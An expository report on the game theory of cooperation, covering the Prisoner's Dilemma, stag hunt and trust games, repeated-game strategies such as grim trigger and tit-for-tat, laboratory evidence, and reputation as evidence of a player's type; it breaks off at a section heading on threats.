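# Cooperation through reputation and predictability

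## The problem of cooperation and what others can observe

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) starts from an example in which Alice is about to trade with Bob, a stranger, and each could profit by cheating. They will probably never meet again, so neither can retaliate later, and courts are little help when contracts have gaps, facts are hard to prove and lawsuits cost money. Heller and Mohlin note that long-distance merchants faced the same problem in the past, as online buyers and sellers do now. Alice can ask around, however, and may hear what Bob did in a couple of earlier deals. She also has to consider that her future partners may hear how she treated him.

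Game theory is the study of situations like this one, where each party's result depends on what the other does. Much of it concerns how past conduct can make cooperation worthwhile for agents who care only about their own payoff. Decision theory, the study of rational choice by a single agent, adds the related question of what changes if the partner can predict the agent's choice in advance. In both cases, the parties do without a binding agreement, the more familiar remedy.

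### Temptation, doubt and exposure

The usual model of Alice and Bob's deal is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of them chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to cooperate (deal honestly) or to defect (cheat). Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1+*g* |
| **Alice defects** | 1+*g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Here *g* > 0 is the extra gain from cheating an honest partner, and *l* > 0 is what an honest trader loses to a cheat. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) uses the same payoffs as Heller and Mohlin, and both papers also require *g* < 1 + *l*. This condition ensures that when only one partner defects, the pair's total payoff, 1 + *g* − *l*, is less than the 2 they get when both cooperate.

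If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 1+*g* by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −*l* by cooperating. Defection is better for her either way, so in game theory terms it dominates cooperation. This holds whatever she believes about Bob. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting gains her an average of *pg* + (1−*p*)*l* over cooperating, which is positive for every *p*. Bob can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 1 by cooperating.

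Ordinary trade has this structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values the other's cap at *k* times their own. In the units above, *g* = *l* = 1/(*k*−1). If each thinks the other's cap is twice as good, *g* and *l* are both 1. If each thinks it is only a tenth better, they are both 10. The smaller the gain from trade, the larger the temptation to cheat relative to that gain.

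In the stag hunt, two hunters may fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other will. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to a story from Rousseau. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare, since 4 is more than 3. But if he thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, he expects 4*p* from hunting stag, so he should do it only if *p* is above three quarters. If he has no idea what the other will do and sets *p* at one half, he should hunt hare.

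*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) uses a rowboat example to distinguish the games. Two men are crossing a lake to a hot dinner. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, each wants to row regardless of what the other does, and there is no problem. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, and the game is a stag hunt. If each has a full set of oars again but there is no dinner, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

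In the trust game, only one player risks being exploited. An investor has one unit of money and can keep it or pass it to a trustee. If she passes it on, it triples, and the trustee either returns two units and keeps one, or keeps all three. He does better by keeping all three. Bracht and Feltovich, in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, explain that the investor foresees this and does not invest. She ends with one unit and he with none, though they could have had two and one. In the eighteenth century, David Hume told a similar story about two farmers. One man's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Neither will help first, because neither expects help in return, and both lose their harvests.

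Moving in turn completely solves the stag hunt. The first hunter goes after the stag, and the second sees this and joins him, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little of interest in that version. Moving in turn doesn't help Hume's farmers, because seeing what the other has done removes doubt but not the temptation to accept his help and give none in return.

### Equilibrium and repetition

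A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two that matter here: both players hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. Both players prefer the first. In the trust game's equilibrium, the investor keeps her money because the trustee would keep anything she sent.

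"One-shot" means that the players meet once and nothing they do affects any later dealing. In a repeated game, another round follows with some probability, called the continuation probability and written δ. δ can also stand for the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one, just as interest makes next year's money worth less than today's. John Nash recognized that the two readings are equivalent when he commented on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. Under either reading, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1−δ), which is 2.5 when δ is 0.6 and 10 when δ is 0.9.

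Repetition helps because a strategy can depend on what happened earlier. For example, a player can cooperate until the partner first defects and then always defect (the "grim trigger"). Two such players are in equilibrium if δ is high enough, but two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ. Skyrms works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with *g* = *l* = 1 in the units used here, δ = 0.6, and only these two strategies allowed. Two trigger players get 2.5 each. A constant defector gets 2 from a trigger player in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the trigger player loses 1. Two defectors get 0 each.

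So the best strategy now depends on the partner's, and the repeated game is a stag hunt. With these numbers, a player should cooperate only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to be a trigger player rather than a defector. Skyrms concludes that repeating the game turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem without solving it. That seems right, and it is easy to forget when someone says that repeated play "explains" cooperation.

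### What a partner can observe

How well any of this works depends on what the partner knows. In the extreme case, the partner knows nothing. Economists call matching anonymous when, in Wolitzky's definition, players choose without seeing whom they face. In a single round of anonymous matching, what Alice does cannot affect how anyone treats her later, so the argument for defection applies in full.

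Others may also observe some of the agent's past actions, its record. Heller and Mohlin let each player see a small random sample of what the partner did to others, as they might through gossip. First-order information covers what the partner did. Higher-order information adds whom the partner did it to and what that person had done before. It can matter a good deal, because cheating a known cheat is not obviously a reason to think badly of the partner.

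A partner may also have cues to character, which are signs of how an agent is disposed to act. These need not come from earlier deals. The philosopher David Gauthier calls an agent "transparent" if others can see its intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them at least "translucent" because they can predict one another fairly well. The intentions of firms and governments may be easier to see, because they often have to deliberate in public.

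A forecast is more specific than a record of what the agent did on other occasions, because the partner acts on a prediction of the choice the agent is about to make. In the extreme case, the partner is an exact replica of the agent. A partner can observe the most when it has the agent's full decision procedure, as when each player is a computer program that can read the other's code.

The order is approximate, because a forecaster may have only the record to work from, and a long record can be more useful than a poor forecast. Heller and Mohlin find that showing partners less of the record can sustain cooperation in a wider range of Prisoner's Dilemmas, so more information does not always increase cooperation.

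It also matters who learns about whom. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for Alice to learn that Bob is steady. In a trust game, the investor needs to know about the trustee, but the trustee has little need to know about her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning that Bob is honest gives Alice no reason to be honest herself, because her expected gain from defecting, *pg* + (1−*p*)*l*, is positive even when *p* is 1. Other people's knowledge of her could give her a reason, either because her conduct today changes what partners do tomorrow or because today's partner has already responded to a forecast of it. Philosophers still dispute whether a forecast gives her any reason to be honest, since she can no longer influence it.

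### Three jobs of past behaviour

Suppose Bob has dealt honestly ten times and Alice hears of it. His record can serve three purposes, and writers use the word "reputation" for all of them.

One way reputation supports cooperation is by providing an incentive. Bob deals honestly because later partners will respond to what he does now. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005) models a seller who can spend an amount *e*, less than 1, to make a product that works. The buyer pays 1 in advance and cannot check the product first. If buyers leave for good after the first failure, a seller who cheats gets 1 once, while a seller who keeps making the effort gets 1−*e* every period, worth a total of (1−*e*)/(1−δ), where δ is the chance of another sale. Honesty is therefore more profitable if δ is greater than *e*. If the effort costs 0.4, for example, the chance of another sale must be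 above 40 per cent. Buyers in this model learn nothing about the seller's character, because every seller would cheat if buyers did not respond.

Past behaviour can also be evidence of an agent's type. When buyers are unsure whether a seller is honest, each good product makes honesty more probable. Cabral uses "reputation" for this case, where people believe an agent "to be something", and "trust" where they expect it "to do something". For convenience, this report uses reputation more broadly, to mean whatever others believe about an agent's type or likely conduct, given its record. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain why the distinction matters. If everyone already knows the firm's payoffs, the game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. Even if a firm has made a high effort a thousand times, under the standard theory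 customers have no reason to think high effort is more likely now than on the first day. They may expect it, but only because they are in an equilibrium where people expect it, and in other equilibria of the same game they don't.

When several equilibria are possible, past behaviour can settle which one to expect by serving as precedent. Wolitzky notes that results on cooperation in large groups assume the players have already coordinated on the desired equilibrium, without explaining how. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer". In 2022, Wolitzky knew of no work on how the problem grows with group size in repeated games.

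One of Skyrms's models illustrates how precedent could coordinate players in place of a choreographer. A group plays the stag hunt, and a central player, the Huntsman, hunts with everybody. Each player chooses the best reply to what their partners did last time, but the Huntsman changes his strategy much less often. If everyone is hunting hare and the Huntsman happens to switch to stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag two rounds later. The players get there just by taking the last round as a guide to the next, without punishing anyone or drawing conclusions about anyone's character. A switch from stag to hare spreads just as easily, and in the long run the group spends about half its time hunting hare.

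If Bob learns that his next deal will be his last, the three jobs are affected differently. The incentive disappears. The evidence is still good if Bob really is honest, but not if he was only protecting his trade. Precedent is still enough in a stag hunt, where following it is in each player's interest, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation in the last round is not an equilibrium. Ten honest deals look the same in all these cases, so a good record is hard to interpret by itself.

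### Two senses of "commitment"

In models of reputation as evidence, a commitment type is an agent that follows a fixed behaviour whatever its payoff, such as a firm that makes a high effort in every period. In the models that Mailath and Samuelson survey, customers think there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that they are dealing with such a firm, and an ordinary firm can then gain by behaving like one. The term can be confusing because the ordinary firm has made no binding commitment and can still cheat at any time.

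A commitment device binds an agent to a future action in a way others can verify, such as a contract with penalties or published code that will be run. A firm that could publicly bind itself to its best fixed action before the customer moved would earn what economists call its Stackelberg payoff. Confusingly, the type that always plays this action is called the "Stackelberg type", even though it has made no binding public commitment.

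The fixed behaviour can come from preferences rather than rigidity. The "committed" firm, for example, might like doing good work. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is strategically equivalent to one in which the players are only uncertain about payoffs in each round. The behaviour also need not be admirable, since some of the committed agents in Heller and Mohlin's population choose at random.

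A stated intention is neither a type nor a commitment device. Even if Alice can see that Bob intends to deal honestly, she can ask why he should follow through when he could gain by cheating. A contract with a large enough penalty removes that gain. If she has only his record, she must judge how likely it is that he would pass up the gain or has later customers to lose.

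## Playing again with the same partner

Grim trigger, the unforgiving strategy in Skyrms's example, may be enough to make Alice and Bob both deal honestly if they expect to deal with each other again. A short calculation shows how likely another round has to be for two self-interested players to keep to the strategy.

Suppose Bob plays grim trigger. If Alice always cooperates, so does he, and her payoffs add up to 1/(1−δ). If she defects now, she earns 1+*g* in this round. Bob then defects for good, her best reply is to defect as well, and she earns 0 from then on. She has no reason to defect if

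1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which is the same as δ ≥ *g*/(1+*g*).

With *g* = 0.5, δ must be at least one third. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 2 in total and cheating is worth 1.5. The threshold rises with the temptation. If two cap traders each think the other's cap is only a tenth better than their own, *g* is 10, and the chance of another trade must be at least about 91 per cent. Alice gains nothing by defecting later either, because she faces the same choice in every round as long as both have cooperated.

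Bob's threat is credible because once Alice has cheated, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain an equilibrium after every history of play, including histories the players never expect to see. Grim trigger is also the strongest punishment available, so Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; final version 2018), in their survey of laboratory experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, take *g*/(1+*g*) as the lowest δ at which any such equilibrium can sustain mutual cooperation.

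All this assumes that a player who cheats has to stay with the same partner. If Alice could leave Bob and start again with someone who knew nothing about her, she could earn 1+*g* every time. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a game in which a pair starts over whenever their actions differ. Cooperation survives only if each new start opens with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, which lowers the payoff from starting over. In the units used here, one round of defection is enough if δ ≥ *g*. At *g* = 0.5, the chance of another round must therefore be at least a half, whereas grim trigger with a fixed partner needs only a third.

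### Too many equilibria

Grim trigger is one of very many equilibria. Alice and Bob can each secure an average payoff of 0 by always defecting. By the folk theorem, for any pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than 0 and that they could reach by some pattern of play, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs if δ is high enough. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.

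Some of these equilibria are lopsided. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, Bob could defect in every fourth round while Alice cooperates throughout. He would average 1.125 per round and she would average 0.5. If both are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection can keep Alice cooperating under this arrangement, just as it can keep both players fully cooperating.

So the theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Dal Bó and Fréchette note that economists commonly get around the problem by assuming that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. Their experiments show that this assumption is often wrong.

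### A known last round

If Alice and Bob have agreed on exactly ten deals, both defect in the tenth because no later deal depends on what they do. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, cooperating in the ninth earns them nothing later, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) gives this argument, called backward induction, as the standard prediction for any Prisoner's Dilemma with a commonly known number of rounds.

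Certainty about which round is last undermines cooperation, but a short game can still sustain it. With δ = 0.5, the players meet only twice on average, yet cooperation can be an equilibrium if *g* is 1 or less. It can't be one in a game known to last exactly a thousand rounds. The unraveling argument also relies on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma having a single equilibrium. A stag hunt repeated ten times doesn't unravel, since hunting stag is already an equilibrium in the last round. Finally, the argument requires each player to be sure of the other's payoffs and reasoning. A little doubt about the partner's type can restore cooperation for much of a finite game.

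People respond to knowing when a game will end, but they seldom reason all the way back from the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Dal Bó, in 2005, found significantly more cooperation in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found a similar difference in a trust game after their subjects had played about forty games. A later experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, in which subjects contributed to a public good, is less favourable to the theory. Subjects did not contribute more when the end was random, although contributions fell further between the first round and the last when the end was fixed. This late collapse is common in finite games.

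### When someone defects by mistake

So far every defection has been deliberate. In practice a parcel can go missing, or Bob can misremember what Alice did last time. Rossetti and Hilbe describe models with both kinds of error, called the "trembling hand" and the "fuzzy mind" respectively. With errors, how players respond to a defection matters a good deal, even if their strategies look identical when all goes well.

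Tit-for-tat is the best-known alternative to grim trigger. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. In generous tit-for-tat, the player cooperates with a fixed probability after the partner defects. A player who uses win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players cooperated or both defected in the last round, and otherwise defects.

The table shows how play continues after one accidental defection between two players with the same strategy. The last column gives the lowest δ at which each strategy deters deliberate defection when nobody makes mistakes, for *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1.

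| Strategy | After one mistaken defection | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both end up defecting for good | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting until another mistake | 1/3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, letting one defection in three pass | Retaliation lasts two rounds on average | 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then both cooperate | 1/2 |

Grim trigger does badly when players make mistakes. If each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average and ends cooperation for good.

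Tit-for-tat is better, though not by as much as its reputation suggests. While the players take turns defecting, each averages (1+*g*−*l*)/2 per round, or 0.25 with these payoffs. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a very long game, two such players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns, however rare the mistakes are. If *g* < δ(1+*l*), which here means any δ above a quarter, Bob also does better to let Alice's mistake pass than to retaliate and start the cycle. So tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at the values of δ where anyone would want to use it.

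The other two strategies recover quickly, but they deter deliberate defection less well. Against a player who forgives a share *q* of defections, a permanent defector earns 1+*g* in that share of later rounds, so deterring permanent defection requires δ(1−*q*) ≥ *g*/(1+*g*). Against win-stay, lose-shift, a defector gains *g* now and loses 1 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes, so deterrence requires δ ≥ *g*. If *g* is above 1, win-stay, lose-shift cannot sustain cooperation at any δ.

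In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find the same two conditions, for grim trigger and for win-stay, lose-shift, using simple reinforcement-learning programs that learn by trial and error and sometimes act at random. They find that grim trigger becomes unstable when the programs are very patient and seldom act at random, while win-stay, lose-shift stays stable and the programs learn it reliably. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in their model. A patient program playing against it drifts towards unconditional cooperation. When the programs chose among whole strategies instead of single actions, they moved from constant defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, then cycled among a few strategies while cooperation stayed close to complete.

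Human subjects, by contrast, do not commonly use win-stay, lose-shift in any of the 17 sets of conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette compare strategies. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together make up the majority in 15 of them. But these experiments showed each subject exactly what the partner had done, so they provide little evidence about how people would cope with frequent errors.

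Tit-for-tat owes its fame to Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran two computer tournaments around 1980. Fourteen game theorists entered strategies for the first, which had a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from readers of journals for small-computer users. Its games continued after each round with probability 0.99654, so they lasted about 289 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, and many readers concluded that it was the best way to play. But a tournament only ranks strategies against the others entered, and in 1993 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found win-stay, lose-shift more successful in simulations where players sometimes made mistakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that winning a tournament does not make a strategy popular.

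### The safer bet

The threshold *g*/(1+*g*) doesn't contain *l*, the loss from being cheated. Alice worked it out assuming that Bob was playing grim trigger, in which case she never suffers that loss. If Bob may be planning to defect from the start, she has to take *l* into account.

Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always, and is choosing between the same two strategies. Grim trigger gives her 1/(1−δ) against the first kind of partner and −*l* against the second, where she loses once and then defects. Always defecting gives her 1+*g* and 0. Grim trigger is the better choice if

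1/(1−δ) − *l* ≥ 1 + *g*, which is the same as δ ≥ (*g*+*l*)/(1+*g*+*l*).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, cooperation passes the fifty-fifty test only if δ is at least 0.6, nearly twice the one third needed for equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced this test for games with several equilibria and called the choice that passes it risk dominant. In Skyrms's example, *g* and *l* are both 1, so the threshold is two thirds. His δ of 0.6 is just below that, so his players needed to be more than half sure of each other.

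The same comparison gives the confidence Alice needs at any δ. She should play grim trigger if her probability that Bob will do so is at least

(1−δ)*l* / [1 − (1−δ)(1+*g*−*l*)].

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, she must be certain at δ = 1/3, about 86 per cent sure at 0.4, 50 per cent sure at 0.6, and 22 per cent sure at 0.8. Cooperation is an equilibrium over this whole range, but at the lower end a slight doubt is enough to prevent it.

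Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds with 266 New York University undergraduates. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.5 in some sessions and 0.75 in others. Combining these two probabilities with three payoffs for mutual cooperation gave six treatments. When a game ended, each subject got a new, randomly chosen partner, so everyone played between 23 and 77 repeated games under the same conditions. The table gives the two thresholds, the confidence a subject needed in the partner, and the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

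| Payoffs | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Safer-bet threshold | Confidence needed | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 2.57, *l* = 1.86 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Never enough | 10% |
| *g* = 2.57, *l* = 1.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| *g* = 0.67, *l* = 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| *g* = 0.67, *l* = 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| *g* = 0.09, *l* = 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
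| *g* = 0.09, *l* = 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

Subjects learned a good deal as they played, which the averages do not show. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 29 per cent of subjects cooperated at first, but fewer than 6 per cent did by rounds 111 to 120 of the session. Where it was an equilibrium but not the safer bet, cooperation fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Where it was both an equilibrium and the safer bet, cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent, though it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. Only the most favourable treatment produced high cooperation in every session.

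Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey of 15 studies, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, shows much the same pattern. In the seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium and 14 per cent where it was not. Under the stricter threshold, the figures were 56 and 16 per cent. The cheated player's loss, *l*, also matters. In one treatment with δ = 0.75, *g* = 1 and *l* = 8, cooperation was comfortably an equilibrium, but hardly anyone cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that where cooperation is an equilibrium but not the safer bet, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games.

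Among experienced players, cooperation reliably breaks down when δ is below the equilibrium threshold. Exceeding both thresholds makes cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The confidence a player needs seems more useful than either threshold, and it correctly orders the six treatments in the table above except for one pair. However, in the pooled data it correlates so closely with the distance between δ and the stricter threshold that the survey could not determine which predicts better. These results also come from games in which players cannot talk to each other. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical δ for players who can talk before choosing their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

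### Precedent

In the laboratory, part of the necessary confidence came from experience with other people. In the pooled data, subjects whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next game, although their new partner was usually someone else. Subjects whose last game had lasted 15 rounds were also about six points more likely to cooperate than those whose last game had lasted five.

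In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of how past play can settle present expectations. One of his examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. Both parties want one of them to ring back while the other waits, and neither much minds who calls. If the original caller rang back last time, both can expect the same again, and each has a reason to act on that expectation because the other does. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity of this kind, in which everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if they do. Precedent is one way a convention can start, because it makes one solution stand out from others that would work equally well.

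Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) that precedent can work even between players who have no common names for their options. For example, Alice and Bob might each have two unmarked buttons and win if they press a matching pair, without knowing which buttons match. Their first guess has an even chance of winning. Once they have won, each can press the same button again, because "the button I pressed last time" now identifies a matching pair. If they miss, they would miss again if both repeated or both switched, so each decides at random whether to switch. On average the first win takes two rounds, and after that they need never miss. Alice and Bob have the same interests in this game, so neither is tempted to break the precedent.

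H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) extends the idea to a population. In each period, some players meet, and each looks at a random sample of recent play by others. They usually choose the best reply to what they saw but occasionally make a mistake. Without mistakes, play in games such as the stag hunt settles into a convention if the samples cover a small enough part of the recent past. If players do make mistakes, but very rarely, a population facing two alternatives spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one.

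The numbers above show why. Suppose each player sees how ten others opened their repeated games, with *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1 and δ = 0.8, and still chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. A player cooperates if more than 22 per cent of the sample did. Three accidental cooperators in the sample are therefore enough to make cooperation the best reply in a population of defectors, while it takes eight accidental defectors to make defection the best reply in a population of cooperators, which is much less likely. At δ = 0.4, defection has the advantage, because it takes nine accidental cooperators to start cooperation and only two accidental defectors to end it.

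It is less clear whether real repeated games settle down like this, and the answer depends on which strategies the model allows. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a result by Oscar Volij in which always defecting is the only strategy that survives rare mistakes in the long run. Their own experiments support neither theories in which people always end up defecting nor theories in which they always end up cooperating. The results fit the more modest idea that people form a view of how others play from the partners they happen to meet. When a player's initial confidence that others will cooperate is close to the level that makes cooperation worthwhile, a few early partners may determine whether that player ends up cooperating or defecting.

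### Past actions and promises

People can judge what a partner will do from the partner's past conduct or from a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the two in three games, each played for ten rounds. No pair met twice in the same game. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a nonbinding message about what they intended to do, which economists call cheap talk. In other sessions, one player saw what the other had done in the previous round against a different opponent. A control group received neither messages nor information about past play.

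The Prisoner's Dilemma had *g* = 1/3 and *l* = 1. In the stag hunt, as in Skyrms's version, cooperating was the better choice only if a player was more than three-quarters sure that the partner would cooperate. The third game was chicken, in which a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. The shares of cooperative choices were as follows.

| | No information | Message | Past action |
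|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the stag hunt, messages matched what the sender then did 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for past actions. It makes sense that messages were more accurate, because a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does and has nothing to gain by luring someone into hunting stag. Past actions may also mislead, since someone who hunted hare last time may only have doubted an earlier partner. Players who received a message promising cooperation cooperated 98 per cent of the time.

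In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains if the partner believes a false promise. About half of those who promised to cooperate did so. Past actions predicted behaviour better than messages did, by 72 per cent to 63, and they also predicted it better in chicken. Bracht and Feltovich found a sharper contrast in the trust game, where cooperation rose substantially when the investor could see the trustee's previous decision, but messages from the trustee had little effect.

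The Prisoner's Dilemma results are hard to explain by incentives alone. Subjects knew there would be exactly ten rounds, so the unravelling argument applied, and defecting paid more whatever they had seen. Yet players cooperated 60 per cent of the time when they saw that their partner had cooperated last time, and 21 per cent when they saw that their partner had defected. Duffy and Feltovich read this as a sign that people will give up some money to reward cooperators. A partner's last move also helped predict the next one. Partners seen to have cooperated did so again 63 per cent of the time, while those seen to have defected cooperated 22 per cent of the time. Some of this consistency does not depend on being watched. In the control group, where nobody could see anyone's past, players cooperated 37 per cent of the time after cooperating and 16 per cent of the time after defecting.

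Showing receivers both the sender's message and the sender's previous action did not help much. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, repeated the three games with receivers who saw both. In half the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied to the last partner. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 35 per cent without the previous message and 39 per cent with it, no better than with a single signal.

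The averages combine two opposite effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, when a sender's message matched their previous action, results were about as good as with one signal or better. When the two conflicted, results were little better than with no information. Conflicting signals were still somewhat informative. In all three games, senders who promised cooperation after defecting went on to cooperate more often than those who announced defection after cooperating, but receivers acted on this difference only in the stag hunt.

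## A track record as evidence about what kind of agent you are

People differ in how they treat others, and their records partly show these differences, as in Duffy and Feltovich's experiments. But once people judge each other by their records, someone who would rather cheat has a reason to behave like someone who wouldn't.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Bob is a commitment type, who always deals honestly, and that an ordinary Bob would cheat in half his deals. She updates this probability with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each honest deal she hears of doubles the odds that Bob is the commitment type, because that type is twice as likely to deal honestly. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven honest deals they are 128 to 99, or 56 per cent, and after ten the probability is above 90 per cent. If she hears that Bob cheated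 even once, the probability falls to zero and stays there.

How much Bob's partner learns from an honest deal depends on how she expects him to act if he isn't the honest type. If she thinks he would have dealt honestly anyway, perhaps to protect his reputation, she learns nothing from the deal about which type he is. So if everyone expects a Bob who isn't the honest type to imitate one who is, he looks no more honest after a hundred honest deals than he did at the start, though he can still lose his reputation by cheating once.

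### Cooperating until near the end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied this idea to a game with a known last round, where cooperation would otherwise unravel. In their model, Alice thinks there is a small chance μ that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, he is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff.

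A tit-for-tat player would never defect just after Alice has cooperated. If Bob ever does, everyone then knows he is ordinary, and both players defect for the rest of the game. His defection therefore earns him at most 1+*g*, and only once.

Bob's payoff from continuing to play tit-for-tat depends on how Alice treats him. She could cooperate until he first defects and then defect for good. With *n* rounds left, this earns her *n* if he is the tit-for-tat player and at worst −*l* if he isn't, so on average at least μ*n* − *l*. Her equilibrium strategy must earn her at least as much on average. She also does no worse against a Bob who imitates tit-for-tat than against the ordinary Bob she expected. Since an imitator always copies her last move, his total stays within 1+*g*+*l* of hers. So because Alice thinks Bob may be a tit-for-tat player, imitating one guarantees him a payoff that grows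 with the number of rounds left.

Allowing for the cases where Alice has recently defected, Bob strictly prefers to keep imitating as long as more than

2 + (2 + 2*g* + 4*l*)/μ

rounds remain. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, that is 72 rounds if μ is 10 per cent and 702 if μ is 1 per cent. The number doesn't depend on the length of the game. In every equilibrium of the kind that Kreps and colleagues study, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that is also independent of the length, so in a long enough game nearly all rounds are cooperative. These ceilings are crude. When Bob is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, the one for the better equilibria still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Alice would in fact defect only in the last.

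The argument holds even if Alice knows that Bob is ordinary, as long as Bob isn't sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues show that he will still play tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive her, and that she will act as if deceived because doing so benefits her too. The argument fails only if it is common knowledge that Bob is ordinary, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

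The kind of doubt Alice has about the other player matters more than its size. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation enough that he isn't tempted to cheat a cooperator in any single round. If only one player might be like this, both defect throughout. If both might be, they cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium but never start in others. The possibility of tit-for-tat supports cooperation better because tit-for-tat responds to what Alice does, so she has something to gain by cooperating even with someone who is only imitating it.

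That makes the choice of tit-for-tat look convenient, and a result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, set out in Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), confirms the suspicion. For any payoffs that give both players more than they get in an equilibrium of the one-shot game, a small chance of a suitably chosen type can support an equilibrium with roughly those payoffs in a long enough finite game. Such a model therefore explains cooperation only if there is an independent reason to expect that type. Guttman offers one in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* by putting rational players into an evolutionary model, so that the uncertainty about tit-for-tat players arises within the model instead of being assumed.

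### Threats

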